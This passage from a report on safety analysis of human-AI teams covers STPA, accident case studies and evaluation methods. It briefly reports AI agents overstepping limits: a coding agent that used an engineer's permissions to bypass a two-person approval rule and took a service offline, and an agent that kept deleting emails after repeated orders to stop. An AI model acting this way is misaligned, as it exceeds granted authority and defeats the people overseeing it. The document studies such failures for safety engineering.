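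For the same reason, adding a second operator may help less than expected. Two independent operators who each catch 60% of unsafe proposals would let through 5% × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.8%. If both use the faulty tracker in the fourth case, about 2.4% would get through. A separate source of information, such as position reports directly from H, might help more than a second person looking at the same screen. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* also identifies reducing information overlap as a way to improve such teams.

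The calculation leaves out the safe proposals that M rejects. M could catch every unsafe proposal by rejecting all proposals, but then the drones would never find the patrol. If M rejects 10% of the safe proposals, those rejections are 9.5% of all proposals, and the analyst should report this figure beside the 2%.

The catch rate is also hard to measure precisely. If M catches 12 of 20 unsafe proposals in a simulator, the 95% confidence interval is about 36% to 81%, so the share that gets through could be from about 1% to 3.2%. Collecting more errors under realistic conditions takes a long time when the AI rarely makes them. In the pathology trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Researchers can insert extra errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did,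 but operators who see many errors may become more careful than they would be at work.

Asking operators how much they trust a system is easier than measuring how often they catch its errors. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023), a review, found that researchers mostly used subjective measures of this kind. Such ratings cannot show how often operators catch errors, because a person may say they distrust a system and approve its proposals anyway.

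### What 695 incidents reveal about AI agents

The calculation covers only an AI that makes proposals and waits for an answer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, also studied systems that act by themselves. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, checked 950 candidates against their sources, and kept 695 in which the failure arose between an AI agent and the people who used or encountered it. They sorted these into 12 failure modes, and one incident can appear under several. They coded autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent carried on by itself between the points where the user was involved.

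| Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy | Constructed example in the drone team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 | H takes a message from P as an order from C |
| Unclear provenance | 224 | 40 | M cannot tell whether a sighting came from a person or from P |
| Limited visibility | 38 | 19 | M cannot see the tasks P issues after the link fails |
| Insufficient control | 81 | 36 | V can recall drones but cannot stop P issuing tasks |
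| Boundary violation | 261 | 91 | P extends a search beyond the area that C set |
| Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 | P marks foggy ground as searched and plans around it |
| No timely intervention | 60 | 54 | A drone reaches the helicopter's path before V can react |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 | V recalls a drone and P sends it back |
| No effective repair | 42 | 20 | A wasted flight uses up the last battery |
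| Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 | P learns from M's rejections and stops proposing woods |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 | P keeps issuing tasks after M's link recovers |
| Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 | M gradually loses the ability to read images without P |

All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that giving an agent less autonomy changes the form of its failures but does not prevent them. An error that would have been a wrong answer at low autonomy may be a completed action at high autonomy. They acknowledge that their method partly explains why no extra modes appeared at high autonomy, because they derived the modes from a collection in which 65% of the incidents were at low autonomy. The counts also reflect what people reported publicly, not how often each failure happens, so an analyst should not use them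 as probabilities in the reliance formula.

These incidents may apply only partly to defence. Most involve software, many involve consumer products, and few of the users had training comparable to a drone operator's. A military crew has a chain of command and usually knows which system it is using, which may make some kinds of role confusion less likely. But the physical danger is greater, an enemy may be trying to cause the failure, and incidents in classified programmes may never reach a public database. Patel, Boardman and colleagues (2025), in *Give us a hand, mate!*, write that partnerships between people and machines typically still involve working alongside each other on separate functions in predictable settings. Incidents involving highly autonomous agents may therefore be more relevant to planned defence systems than to many current ones.

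Individual incidents can still suggest what to check. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights, bypassed a rule that two people must approve certain changes, and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Armed forces also use two-person rules, so an analyst should find out whose permissions an AI system uses and whether those permissions can count as one of the required approvals. In another case, a user repeatedly told an agent to stop deleting her emails, but it continued until she reached her computer and shut down the process. For the drone team, this is a reason to test whether V can stop P through a channel that works even when P does not respond to instructions.

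Defence organisations could also collect their own evidence. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends that officers responsible for AI in military units document system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already report mishaps. To estimate how well operators catch errors, these officers would also need to record the unsafe proposals that operators rejected, which ordinary accident reports leave out.

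## Checking an analysis against accidents and other evidence

The methods described so far produce long lists of ways a team could cause harm, but they can still miss important ones. An analyst can check a list against past accidents, the results of another method, the work of other analysts and the requirements of a standard. These checks catch different mistakes. For example, an accident report may contain a cause that nobody thought of, while a standard mainly shows whether someone skipped a step.

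### Two ways to study an accident

Rasmussen's AcciMap charts a single accident, with a row for each level of his control structure, from government down to equipment and surroundings. The analyst places each contributing factor in its row, draws arrows from causes to effects, and keeps asking what made each factor possible. The chart fits on a page and can connect a budget decision to an event in a cockpit. However, the analyst chooses which arrows to draw and when to stop looking for causes at higher levels.

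CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for applying STAMP to past accidents. The analyst identifies the hazard and the safety constraint that the system failed to enforce, then draws the control structure as it was at the time. For each controller, the analyst records its responsibilities, actions and beliefs, and why its actions seemed reasonable. The analyst then looks for problems that affected several controllers, such as poor communication or gradual changes in working practice, and recommends improvements. CAST takes longer than an AcciMap but explains people's decisions in more detail.

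### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, they killed both crew members of a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, they killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss. In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review, *Patriot System Performance*.

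Patriot's computer classified radar tracks using written rules. It considered the flight path and other characteristics, including whether an aircraft answered a coded radio challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The descending Tornado matched these criteria. It also gave no IFF reply, probably because its equipment had failed.

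The Patriot crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. Such a symbol shows the computer's classification but not how closely the track fits the criteria. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

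The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they knew less about the air traffic around them. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence at a track with this classification.

The US review concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to this war. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If, as a hypothetical example, the system had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms and at most nine true ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would then have been wrong about four times out of five.

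The review also noted that exercises had already shown that one type of IFF performed poorly, but it could not explain why nobody had fixed the problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. People in the organisation knew about the hazard, but schedules and incentives kept that knowledge from changing decisions.

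An analyst can turn each of these factors into a question about another team. The last column below does this for the constructed drone team.

| Factor | In the Tornado shooting | Question for the constructed drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad criteria matched a friendly aircraft | What does P often mistake for searched ground or for a person? |
| Display | The screen showed a missile symbol | Can M see how old and how uncertain P's information is? |
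| Training | The crew had learned to trust the system and had little practice with false alarms | Has M practised rejecting proposals that look sensible but are wrong? |
| Communications | Equipment had not arrived | Will the team fly before all its radios are in place? |
| Doctrine | The crew could fire on the computer's classification | What may P do without a second source of information? |
| Procurement | A known identification problem remained | Who has to act when exercises reveal a fault? |

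The question about communications exposes a gap in the constructed analysis, which considered what happens if M's link fails but not what happens if nobody has installed it yet. A control structure copied from design documents would include the link whether or not anyone had installed it.

The comparison is only fair if the analyst has not read the accident report beforehand, because hindsight makes the important causes look obvious. Someone else should give the analyst only the information that designers had at the time. The analyst then completes the hazard analysis, and the two of them check which of the accident's causes it contains.

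### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. Controllers in a US radar aircraft had been in contact with the Black Hawks but did not warn the fighter pilots.

Leveson examines the case at length in *Engineering a Safer World*. The helicopters were using a different radio frequency from the fighters and the wrong IFF code for the area. The radar aircraft had one controller for traffic heading to the zone and another for traffic inside it, and neither was clearly responsible for the helicopters. The Army and the Air Force had each developed arrangements that worked well enough on their own.

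The case shows the danger of concentrating on the AI in a human-AI team. In the constructed example, C's failure to pass on the helicopter's route could cause a collision even if P worked perfectly.

### What carries over to learned AI

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public official inquiry of similar depth into a defence accident involving a learned AI system, perhaps partly because of secrecy. Analysts therefore have to work from older cases like the Patriot shootings and decide which of their lessons still apply.

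Most of the lessons about people and organisations from accidents with older systems also apply to AI. A crew with a minute to decide, missing radio equipment and little practice with false alarms would be in similar danger if a learned model had classified the track. The arithmetic about rare threats also applies to any classifier. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not exceptional, since conventional software has long behaved in ways that surprised its makers.

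Finding the cause of a wrong classification would be harder, however. The British board could examine Patriot's criteria and conclude that they were too broad, but a learned classifier has no list of criteria to examine. Investigators would need the exact version of the model and the recorded sensor data, and they would have to run the model repeatedly with small changes to the input to see what affected the result. If the supplier had replaced the model or nobody had saved the data, they might never find the cause.

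The effects of a repair are also harder to predict for a learned model than for a written rule. When engineers tighten a rule, they can work out which tracks it will now exclude. Retraining a model to correct one error may introduce others, so engineers have to repeat earlier tests. Operators may also struggle to anticipate the model's errors. A crew can learn that a descending aircraft may resemble a missile, but a learned model's mistakes may not follow any pattern that people recognise.

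Kroll and colleagues recommend traceability, the ability to connect a system's behaviour to the decisions and requirements behind it. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose. Software tools save old versions of code automatically, but developers often leave only scattered notes about why a requirement changed. The constructed drone team's log of what P received and sent should therefore also record P's version and the reason for any recent change to it.

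### Comparing STPA with other methods

In the fertiliser-plant study described earlier, STPA identified causes of a fire that a larger HAZOP team had missed. Comparisons with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees often report similar results. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) summarise several in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. Researchers at Beihang University found that fault trees and FMEA had been ineffective against software and hardware behaviour that led to 20 serious flight-safety events. In a helicopter study by MIT and the University of Alabama, STPA revealed hazards that the standard assessment had omitted or rated as less severe than they were. The summary may give too favourable a picture of STPA because it is selective and John Thomas co-developed the method.

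FRAM is harder to compare with STPA because the two methods produce different kinds of results. In the constructed example, FRAM showed how ordinary habits could combine to overload M, while STPA showed how M could approve a task without knowing the helicopter's current route. Counting each method's findings would be a poor way to judge which was more useful.

The most detailed case in Thomas and Van Houdt's collection concerns software that shuts down a jet engine stuck at high thrust on the ground. Rolls-Royce applied STPA to one such system in 2014, after standard safety assessments and two years of flight testing. The analysis found a catastrophic design flaw that the earlier work had missed, and 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour.

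Slides by vanHoudt and Thomas, *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, show how software of this kind can cause a shutdown in flight. The software compares the thrust the pilots have commanded with the thrust the engine is producing. It shuts the engine down if the commanded thrust is low, the actual thrust is high and it wrongly registers the aircraft as on the ground. In certain conditions, moving the thrust levers unusually quickly could shut down both engines without any component failing.

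Regulators had approved similar software on other aircraft without an STPA analysis. That software shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016 and again on another flight in 2018, although neither event caused an accident. The software and procedures were changed only after the second event. Thomas and Van Houdt report that these changes matched the solutions STPA had produced years earlier. The case is good evidence that STPA can find a serious flaw in advance, but it also shows that a correct finding about one system may not lead to fixes in similar systems.

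### The regulators' trial

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a trial in which about 20 specialists evaluated STPA. They came from the FAA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. They took a short course and applied STPA to real systems that had already passed standard assessments. A separate team collected reports of problems in service, which the specialists saw only after finishing their analyses.

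Thomas and Van Houdt report that the specialists found safety-critical flaws that professional teams had overlooked. In the survey afterwards, everyone whose answers appear in the slides agreed that STPA would produce important insights that current processes don't. 87% thought safety assessments should include STPA, and 75% expected they would. For the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automation contributed to two fatal crashes, 69% said STPA would catch the problems more reliably than current practice. Some of the others gave no answer, and not everyone could stay for all of the 737 MAX discussions because they overran.

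Withholding the service reports from the specialists was a sensible precaution against hindsight. But the trial had no comparison group of specialists who analysed the same systems afresh using conventional methods. The systems had already had problems in service, so the trial cannot show how much time analysts would spend on false leads when a design is sound.

The survey records individual opinions, and the agencies took no official position. Nobody applied STPA to a complete certification project. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge these limits and call for a larger trial on a real application.

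### A test plan for an autonomous wingman

*Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) compares two safety plans for the same US Air Force flight test. In the test, a crewed aircraft stood in for an uncrewed wingman. Software flew the crewed aircraft in formation with another aircraft, and a safety pilot on board could take over. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School wrote one plan in the usual way, and Montes, an Air Force major, wrote the other using STPA.

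The students' plan named one hazard, a mid-air collision during formation flying, with three causes: aircrew error, a software error and losing sight of the other aircraft. Montes listed 392 unsafe control actions, about 250 of which concerned the new system or how the team would test it. These numbers are not directly comparable, because "aircrew error" could cover dozens of his entries.

The precautions in each plan make a fairer comparison. Montes listed 46 measures to take before or during the flights, and 28 of them were missing from the students' plan. For example, he noticed that pilots had to enter an extra digit on the panel that set the wingman's height below the leader. A pilot who left it out could enter 60 feet instead of 600. Montes's plan therefore required the pilot to read the number aloud so that the safety pilot could check it. The students included one precaution that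 he missed, a minimum height above the ground, which mattered because some routes passed near mountains.

The students spent about 10 hours on their plan and Montes spent about 60, which he estimated a well-prepared team could reduce to 40. Some of the additional findings may therefore have come from the extra time. To separate the effect of time from that of the method, someone would have to give the students another 30 or 50 hours with their own method.

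Eight flight-test professionals completed a survey about the plans. Seven said the STPA plan was more informative and seven said it was easier to put into practice, including the three students, who had helped write the other plan. The respondents also said that STPA took longer and its results could be hard to navigate on a large project. They knew that Montes had written the STPA plan, and eight people are too few to represent the profession.

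### Finding causes and preventing harm

None of these comparisons measured whether STPA reduced accidents. A finding prevents harm only if someone accepts it and changes the design or procedure, and the change works without creating a worse problem. In the wingman project, reading the height aloud might prevent a wrong entry, but it could also become a routine that neither pilot pays attention to, and Montes did not test either possibility.

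Accident rates are also hard to use as evidence. Suppose that teams like the constructed one fly 1,000 missions a year and average one collision per 10,000 missions. They would expect one collision in ten years. If STPA halved the risk, they would expect one in twenty years, and by then they would probably have replaced the drones, the software and many of the people.

Events that happen more often than accidents can provide evidence sooner. An analyst could count how often V has to recall a drone from the helicopter's path before and after a change in procedure. Simulator crews could face the same events with the old and new designs. Fewer recalls would be encouraging, unless V was noticing fewer conflicts. Reports on hazard analyses should therefore state separately how many causes analysts found, how many led to a change, and any measured effect of those changes.

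### Do analysts agree with each other?

If two people apply the same method to the same system and get very different results, the results depend heavily on who applies it. In the study described earlier, Hulme and colleagues found only weak to moderate reliability for STPA and two network-based methods. By contrast, Thomas and Van Houdt cite tests in which practitioners with standard STPA training consistently found the serious flaws in the engine software.

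These results may be compatible, because analysts could all find the most serious problem in a system and still disagree about many smaller ones. Agreeing on a known flaw in a single system is also easier than agreeing on a complete list of findings. The engine tests suggest that trained analysts can find a particular kind of flaw, while the study by Hulme and colleagues better indicates how much an analyst's full list would change if someone else did the work.

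Overlap between analysts can also give a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If one analyst finds *n₁* scenarios, another finds *n₂*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose two analysts of the constructed drone team find 30 and 24 scenarios, with 12 in common. Together they have found 42, and the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 12 = 60, so about 18 scenarios are missing from both lists. The formula assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every scenario was equally easy to find. If both relied on the same interviews, they probably share blind spots, which would make the true number missing higher. The estimate also counts trivial and fatal scenarios equally.

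When analysts disagree, they should find out why instead of averaging their results, which would hide the reason. One of them may have known something the other did not, used a different boundary, or made a mistake.

### Analyses drafted by language models

Large language models can draft a hazard analysis in minutes. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reviews several tests of the quality of their output. In a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for an STPA. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses about hazards. When Qi and colleagues asked four models to carry out HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were valid. Newer models may do considerably better, so these figures are a poor guide to current performance.

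An expert can correct a wrong entry but may not notice a missing one. Siddique argues that a model's draft makes missing entries harder to notice in four ways. It influences which kinds of hazard the reviewer considers, and it draws effort into checking existing entries. Reviewers may also doubt a hazard that the model did not mention, and managers may allow less time for review because the draft arrived quickly.

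Siddique expresses this as a formula. Let *h* be the share of hazards that a person would find alone, *q* the share that the model finds, *a* the share of the person's ability that remains after seeing the draft, and *t* the effect of having less time. With one reviewer, the expected share of hazards found is:

Q = q + (1 − q) × a × t × h

Siddique sets *h* at 0.85, *q* at 0.65 and *t* at 0.6. The value of *a* combines the narrower view, the effort spent on checking and the self-doubt, and is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. The result is 68%, well below the 85% the person would have found alone. If the person works first and then asks the model for gaps, Siddique's formula for that arrangement gives 90%.

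These percentages are illustrative, not measured, because Siddique chose the values as plausible examples. The lowest factor, 0.3, assumes that a reviewer who spends 30% of their effort looking for new hazards keeps only 30% of their ability to find them. In practice, a reviewer may make most of their discoveries in the first few hours of searching. Siddique also gives 88% for people and a model working independently, but that calculation uses three people. Three reviewers who start from the draft would reach about 73% under the same assumptions, so part of the apparent benefit comes from having more people.

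The recommendation to start with human work is still reasonable, since it takes little extra effort and protects against a known form of automation bias. For the constructed drone team, two analysts could write their own lists and then ask a model what is missing. They should record which entries came from the model and check each one against the actual equipment and procedures. Agreement from a second copy of the same model would be weak evidence, because both copies are likely to have the same gaps.

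### Reviewing the work against a standard

In March 2025, the engineering organisation SAE published J3307, a standard for STPA in all industries. It defines the steps of an analysis and the results each step should produce. Government bodies and large companies had begun to require suppliers to use STPA, and contracts can now cite the standard to specify what counts as a complete analysis.

*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a US government project. A team of experienced engineers had tried for several years to apply STPA to an important information system, but the work was not producing what its sponsors expected. The auditors examined the team's documents, interviewed people and scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed).

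| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0, not addressed | 57 |
| 1, partially addressed | 10 |
| 2, mostly addressed | 1 |
| 3, fully addressed | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team had used STPA's vocabulary but had not done most of the required work. Thomas and Young identify three main causes: the project had no experienced person to guide the analysis, its members had no formal training in STPA, and nobody had written a plan for reviews and quality control. By comparison, they say an Air Force team with training and guidance took one to two weeks to apply STPA before flight tests of an AI-flown aircraft.

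The scores should be read with some caution because SAE published J3307 only in March 2025, after the project had begun, so the engineers could not have followed it from the start. Thomas and Young also have a stake in the explanation, since Thomas helped develop STPA and Young created its security version and works as a consultant. They may well be right to recommend more training and expert guidance, but the audit did not test whether these would have rescued the project.

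If successful projects count as evidence for STPA but poor results are always blamed on poor execution, no result can count against the method. A standard can help avoid this if auditors score how well each project followed it before they know how useful the results were. They could then check whether projects with high scores find and prevent more problems.

Following J3307 does not guarantee that an analysis is true. An analyst could complete every step correctly but rely on written procedures that the crew does not follow, and the resulting analysis would meet the standard but misrepresent the team. A reviewer should therefore check a few entries against logs, equipment and interviews.

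Kroll and colleagues support systems approaches like Leveson's, but they argue that documents and audits can become rituals that people mistake for safety. An organisation may produce records to satisfy a requirement without changing its decisions. They add that simulations and failure exercises can also become hazards if people think they have "solved" safety. The same argument applies to a STAMP analysis that has passed its review.

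One remedy they suggest is giving critics a formal role in challenging safety claims, but they note that this has little effect when colleagues regard the criticism as part of the procedure. A critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. An analysis of the constructed drone team could meet every item in J3307 and show that nobody can order P to stop issuing tasks, but the drones would remain just as dangerous if the commander approved the team without changing this.

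## What current models leave out

A method's limits remain even when an analyst follows a standard correctly. Every model described so far starts from a description of the team at one point in time. That description goes out of date, may omit agents that appear later, and usually contains no probabilities. It also tends to represent a jammed radio in the same way as a broken one, and to cover the crew in more detail than the companies and offices behind it.

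### Behaviour that changes while the diagram stays the same

A control structure shows who can send what to whom. In the constructed drone team, the supplier could retrain P on new images without changing those connections. Suppose the old version proposed a second pass over ground hidden by fog, while the new one finds more people in clear weather but marks foggy ground as searched. The arrows in the diagram would still be correct, but any scenario that relied on P's second passes would be wrong. P could also get worse without an update, such as when snow covers ground that was green in its training images.

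STPA does consider such causes. The loss scenario prompts in the *STPA Handbook* include a control algorithm that becomes inadequate over time and a sensor that meets unanticipated conditions. They help an analyst anticipate a change, but they do not help anyone notice that it has happened.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) extends STPA to software that adjusts itself. The analyst separates the system that does the work from the system that adjusts it and looks for causes of hazards in both, based on the types of adjustment. In the constructed example, a program might make P report more doubtful shapes at dusk. The analyst could ask what happens if this change comes late, or if M does not know about it. The method suits adjustments that designers can list beforehand, but retraining can alter P's responses to many kinds of image at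 once, and nobody can list all those changes in advance.

Another proposal is to continue the analysis after the system enters service. *Using Active STPA in Cybersecurity Data Analysis* (Kusumoto and Lahoz, 2024) describes feeding operating data back into an existing STPA to find signs that a hazard is becoming more likely and to reassess the assumptions behind it. This could reveal that P now proposes fewer second passes in fog. But the analyst still looks for signs of hazards already listed, and the data arrive only after the team has flown with the changed system.

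The speed of development is also a problem. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, uses the term "learning lag" for development that outpaces an organisation's ability to learn from it. A health regulator told him that update cycles could be as short as days, and even that "the design of a device could be changing with every patient". If the constructed team's supplier releases an update every two weeks and each new analysis takes three weeks, analysts who examine every version fall another week behind with each update, and the crew always flies a version that nobody has finished analysing.

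The supplier could release updates less often, but then known faults would remain in use longer. The analysts could save time by recording which of P's behaviours each finding depends on, such as "proposes a second pass when fog hides the ground". After an update, they would test those behaviours and reopen only the findings that depend on one that has changed. These tests would miss any new behaviour that no finding mentions, so the analysts would still need to do a full review from time to time.

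### Agents that nobody drew

Analysts usually assume that they can name the agents before the operation begins. Suppose the supplier replaces P with a planner that can start other AI agents, such as one to search the images of each wood and one to merge the results. The number of agents then depends on the day's search, and agents can form links and subgroups that are not in the model. With *n* agents, the possible pairs and the possible subgroups of two or more are:

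pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

subgroups = 2ⁿ − n − 1

Six agents can form 15 pairs and 57 subgroups of two or more, while twenty can form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 subgroups. Most of those subgroups will never form or will do no harm, but an analyst cannot check each one to find out which matter.

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, combine research from several fields on people who oversee many AI agents. They describe role conflicts, coordination failures, and errors that grow as one agent's output becomes another's input. In the constructed team, the agent responsible for one wood might mark foggy ground as searched. The merging agent would accept this, and the planner would send the drones elsewhere. M would see a complete map with no sign of the original uncertainty. M might also face so many plausible search plans that comparing them would take longer than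 flying one. Their conceptual model is untested, so it can help identify possible problems but not estimate how often they occur.

One possible fix is to analyse the rules for creating agents instead of every agent that might exist. For example, designers could require that any agent P starts can propose tasks but not issue them, can contact only P, and loses its permissions when its job ends. A few such rules would exclude most of the million subgroups. The software must enforce them through access rights, since an agent might not follow a written instruction. The rules would also prevent some of the useful improvisation that advocates of self-organising teams want to encourage.

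This works only where one organisation can set the rules. Axelsson (2020), in *Towards a Unified Approach to System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, points out that safety and security are especially hard to achieve when independent systems share responsibility. If H belonged to an allied force with its own AI planner, the drone team's designers could limit only what P accepts from outside, not which agents that planner started.

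### Scenarios without rates

STPA and FRAM don't estimate how often each scenario will occur, so analysts need another way to set priorities. A guide by VTT, Finland's national research centre, uses a risk priority number to pick out the most critical STPA results. This kind of number comes from failure modes and effects analysis, where analysts usually multiply ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. In the constructed team, a collision rated 10, 1 and 4 would score 40, and so would a wasted flight rated 2, 10 and 2. The scores can help organise a discussion, but two scenarios with the same score do not necessarily pose the same risk.

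Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, want to include the relationship between people, technology and organisation in the risk equation itself. They start from a standard definition of risk as a set of scenarios *s*, each with a likelihood *f* and consequences *c*, and place a new variable, socio-technical alignment (STA), in front of it:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

STA is greater than 0 and at most 2. A value below 1 means good alignment reduces the risk, 1 means alignment has no effect, and a value above 1 means poor alignment increases the risk. STA depends on three indirect measures: how clearly the AI's task and limits are communicated, how competent the operators are and how much they trust the system, and how strong the organisation's training and safety culture are.

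Flehmig and colleagues give the example of a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen, in which an AI predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. The designers can add software that monitors the AI and checks its input. A conventional calculation would probably show a lower risk with these additions because the AI would miss fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues reasonably point out that the additions could also confuse operators, require more skill from them, and produce warnings that conflict with their own judgment, so extra safeguards may not always help.

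The variable is harder to defend. There is no formula for combining the three measures, and the example includes no values, so the equation produces no result. If "×" means ordinary multiplication, the worst possible organisation can at most double the risk. In the constructed reliance calculation, an operator who stopped checking altogether would raise the share of unsafe proposals accepted from 2% to 5%, which is more than double. A single multiplier also moves the risk in every scenario in the same direction, whereas making M check each proposal more slowly might prevent a collision but leave part of the valley unsearched.

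An analyst could avoid these problems by including human and organisational effects directly in each scenario's likelihood. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the standard equation allows this, but worry that analysts will overlook these effects. For now, STA works better as a reminder to consider them than as a number. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to develop and validate the measures, and that their example is not a formal validation.

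### Can language models stand in for a crew?

Human reliability analysis usually estimates the probability that one operator will get a task wrong, then adjusts it for conditions such as stress. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEAM-SimHRA* that this leaves out interactions between crew members. They simulate a nuclear control-room crew using three agents that run on the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. A prompt gives each agent a real crew member's knowledge, duties, rank and likely behaviour under stress.

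The agents receive events from a real accident, following its original timeline. Each round of conversation represents about ten minutes of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island or two minutes of the 1986 accident at Chernobyl. The language model then scores the conversation on how long the crew took to find the right diagnosis or action, how many procedural decisions were wrong, how much dissent was suppressed, whether pressure from the top reached the lowest rank, and how firmly the crew held to a wrong explanation.

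A run passed if every relevant score fell within a range based on the accident's history. Excluding eight runs whose scores the software could not read, 10 of 23 Three Mile Island runs (43.5%) and 10 of 19 Chernobyl runs (52.6%) passed. In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the agents took an average of 134.8 minutes to find the answer, compared with about 138 minutes for the real crew.

That match is weaker evidence than it appears. A hidden moderator, also a language model, checked each round against the historical record and privately corrected agents who strayed from it, for example by starting to recover the reactor too early. In both accidents, it most often corrected agents for reaching a more rational interpretation than the real operators had. The delays in all 23 Three Mile Island runs fell between 130 and 140 minutes, a difference of one round, so they may mainly reflect the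 timetable and the moderator. Xiao and colleagues compare the moderator to the unspoken institutional pressures on real operators, but those pressures did not depend on knowing how the accident would end.

The simulation scored 100% for suppressed dissent in every valid run, which Xiao and colleagues consider strong evidence that it captures the effect of hierarchy. However, dissent failed in both accidents they simulated, and they did not simulate an emergency in which a junior operator spoke up and the crew listened. The test therefore cannot show whether the simulation can distinguish crews that suppress dissent from crews that don't.

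Every failed run failed on procedural errors, where scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to the scoring and treat the pass rates as lower bounds on the simulation's fidelity. But the moderator was active in every run, so the rates could just as easily be too high.

The study compares simulated crews with the written records of two real crews, but not with live crews or crews in a training simulator. A stronger test would give people and agents the same unfamiliar emergencies, including some that most crews handle well, with the moderator switched off. Researchers could then compare the full range of delays and decisions, not just the average. Xiao and colleagues hope such simulations will eventually supply figures for risk assessments, but without that kind of test, analysts should not use the figures as error rates.

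The need for a moderator suggests that agents left alone give up a wrong explanation sooner than people under pressure do. An analyst who used agents to play the constructed drone team might therefore underestimate how long M would go on trusting an old helicopter position. The agents could still help the analyst think of questions for a trial with people.

### Enemies who choose the moment

Adversaries can attack the links that a human-AI team depends on by jamming signals, sending false positions or altering images. The *STPA Handbook* adds a question about adversaries to each scenario, which covers control actions and feedback that someone injects, spoofs, tampers with, intercepts or discloses. In its aircraft-braking example, the brakes might fail to engage because an attacker sends a false wheel speed or floods the connection so that the correct speed arrives late.

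Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, present STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA that focuses on security. They concentrate on the vulnerable state that a threat exploits rather than on the threat itself. The constructed drone team, for example, could require a second source of helicopter positions without knowing who might falsify the first. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) argues that this approach is efficient because controlling one vulnerability may reduce several threats. Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, add that defences designed around threats often arrive too late and neglect the setting in which the system will operate.

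Intent therefore plays a small part in these methods, although it can greatly change how often a dangerous combination occurs. Suppose M's link is down 1% of the time and the helicopter is near the drones 5% of the time. If these events are independent, they coincide 0.05% of the time. An enemy who can see the helicopter could jam the link whenever the helicopter nears the drones, which could raise the overlap to 5%, a hundred times as much. An enemy who knows about the takeover rule has a good reason to do this, because jamming also removes M's power to reject P's tasks.

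STPA-Sec can also miss attacks that don't disrupt the system. Suppose an enemy intercepts P's search tasks and infers the patrol's likely position. The drones keep their distance from the helicopter and search the whole valley on time, so neither hazard in the constructed analysis occurs, yet the enemy reaches the patrol first. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises STPA-Sec for neglecting confidentiality when it has no direct effect on safety, and proposes following the flow of data instead. For the drone team, the analyst should add "the enemy learns where the patrol is" to the losses and trace everyone who receives the search tasks.

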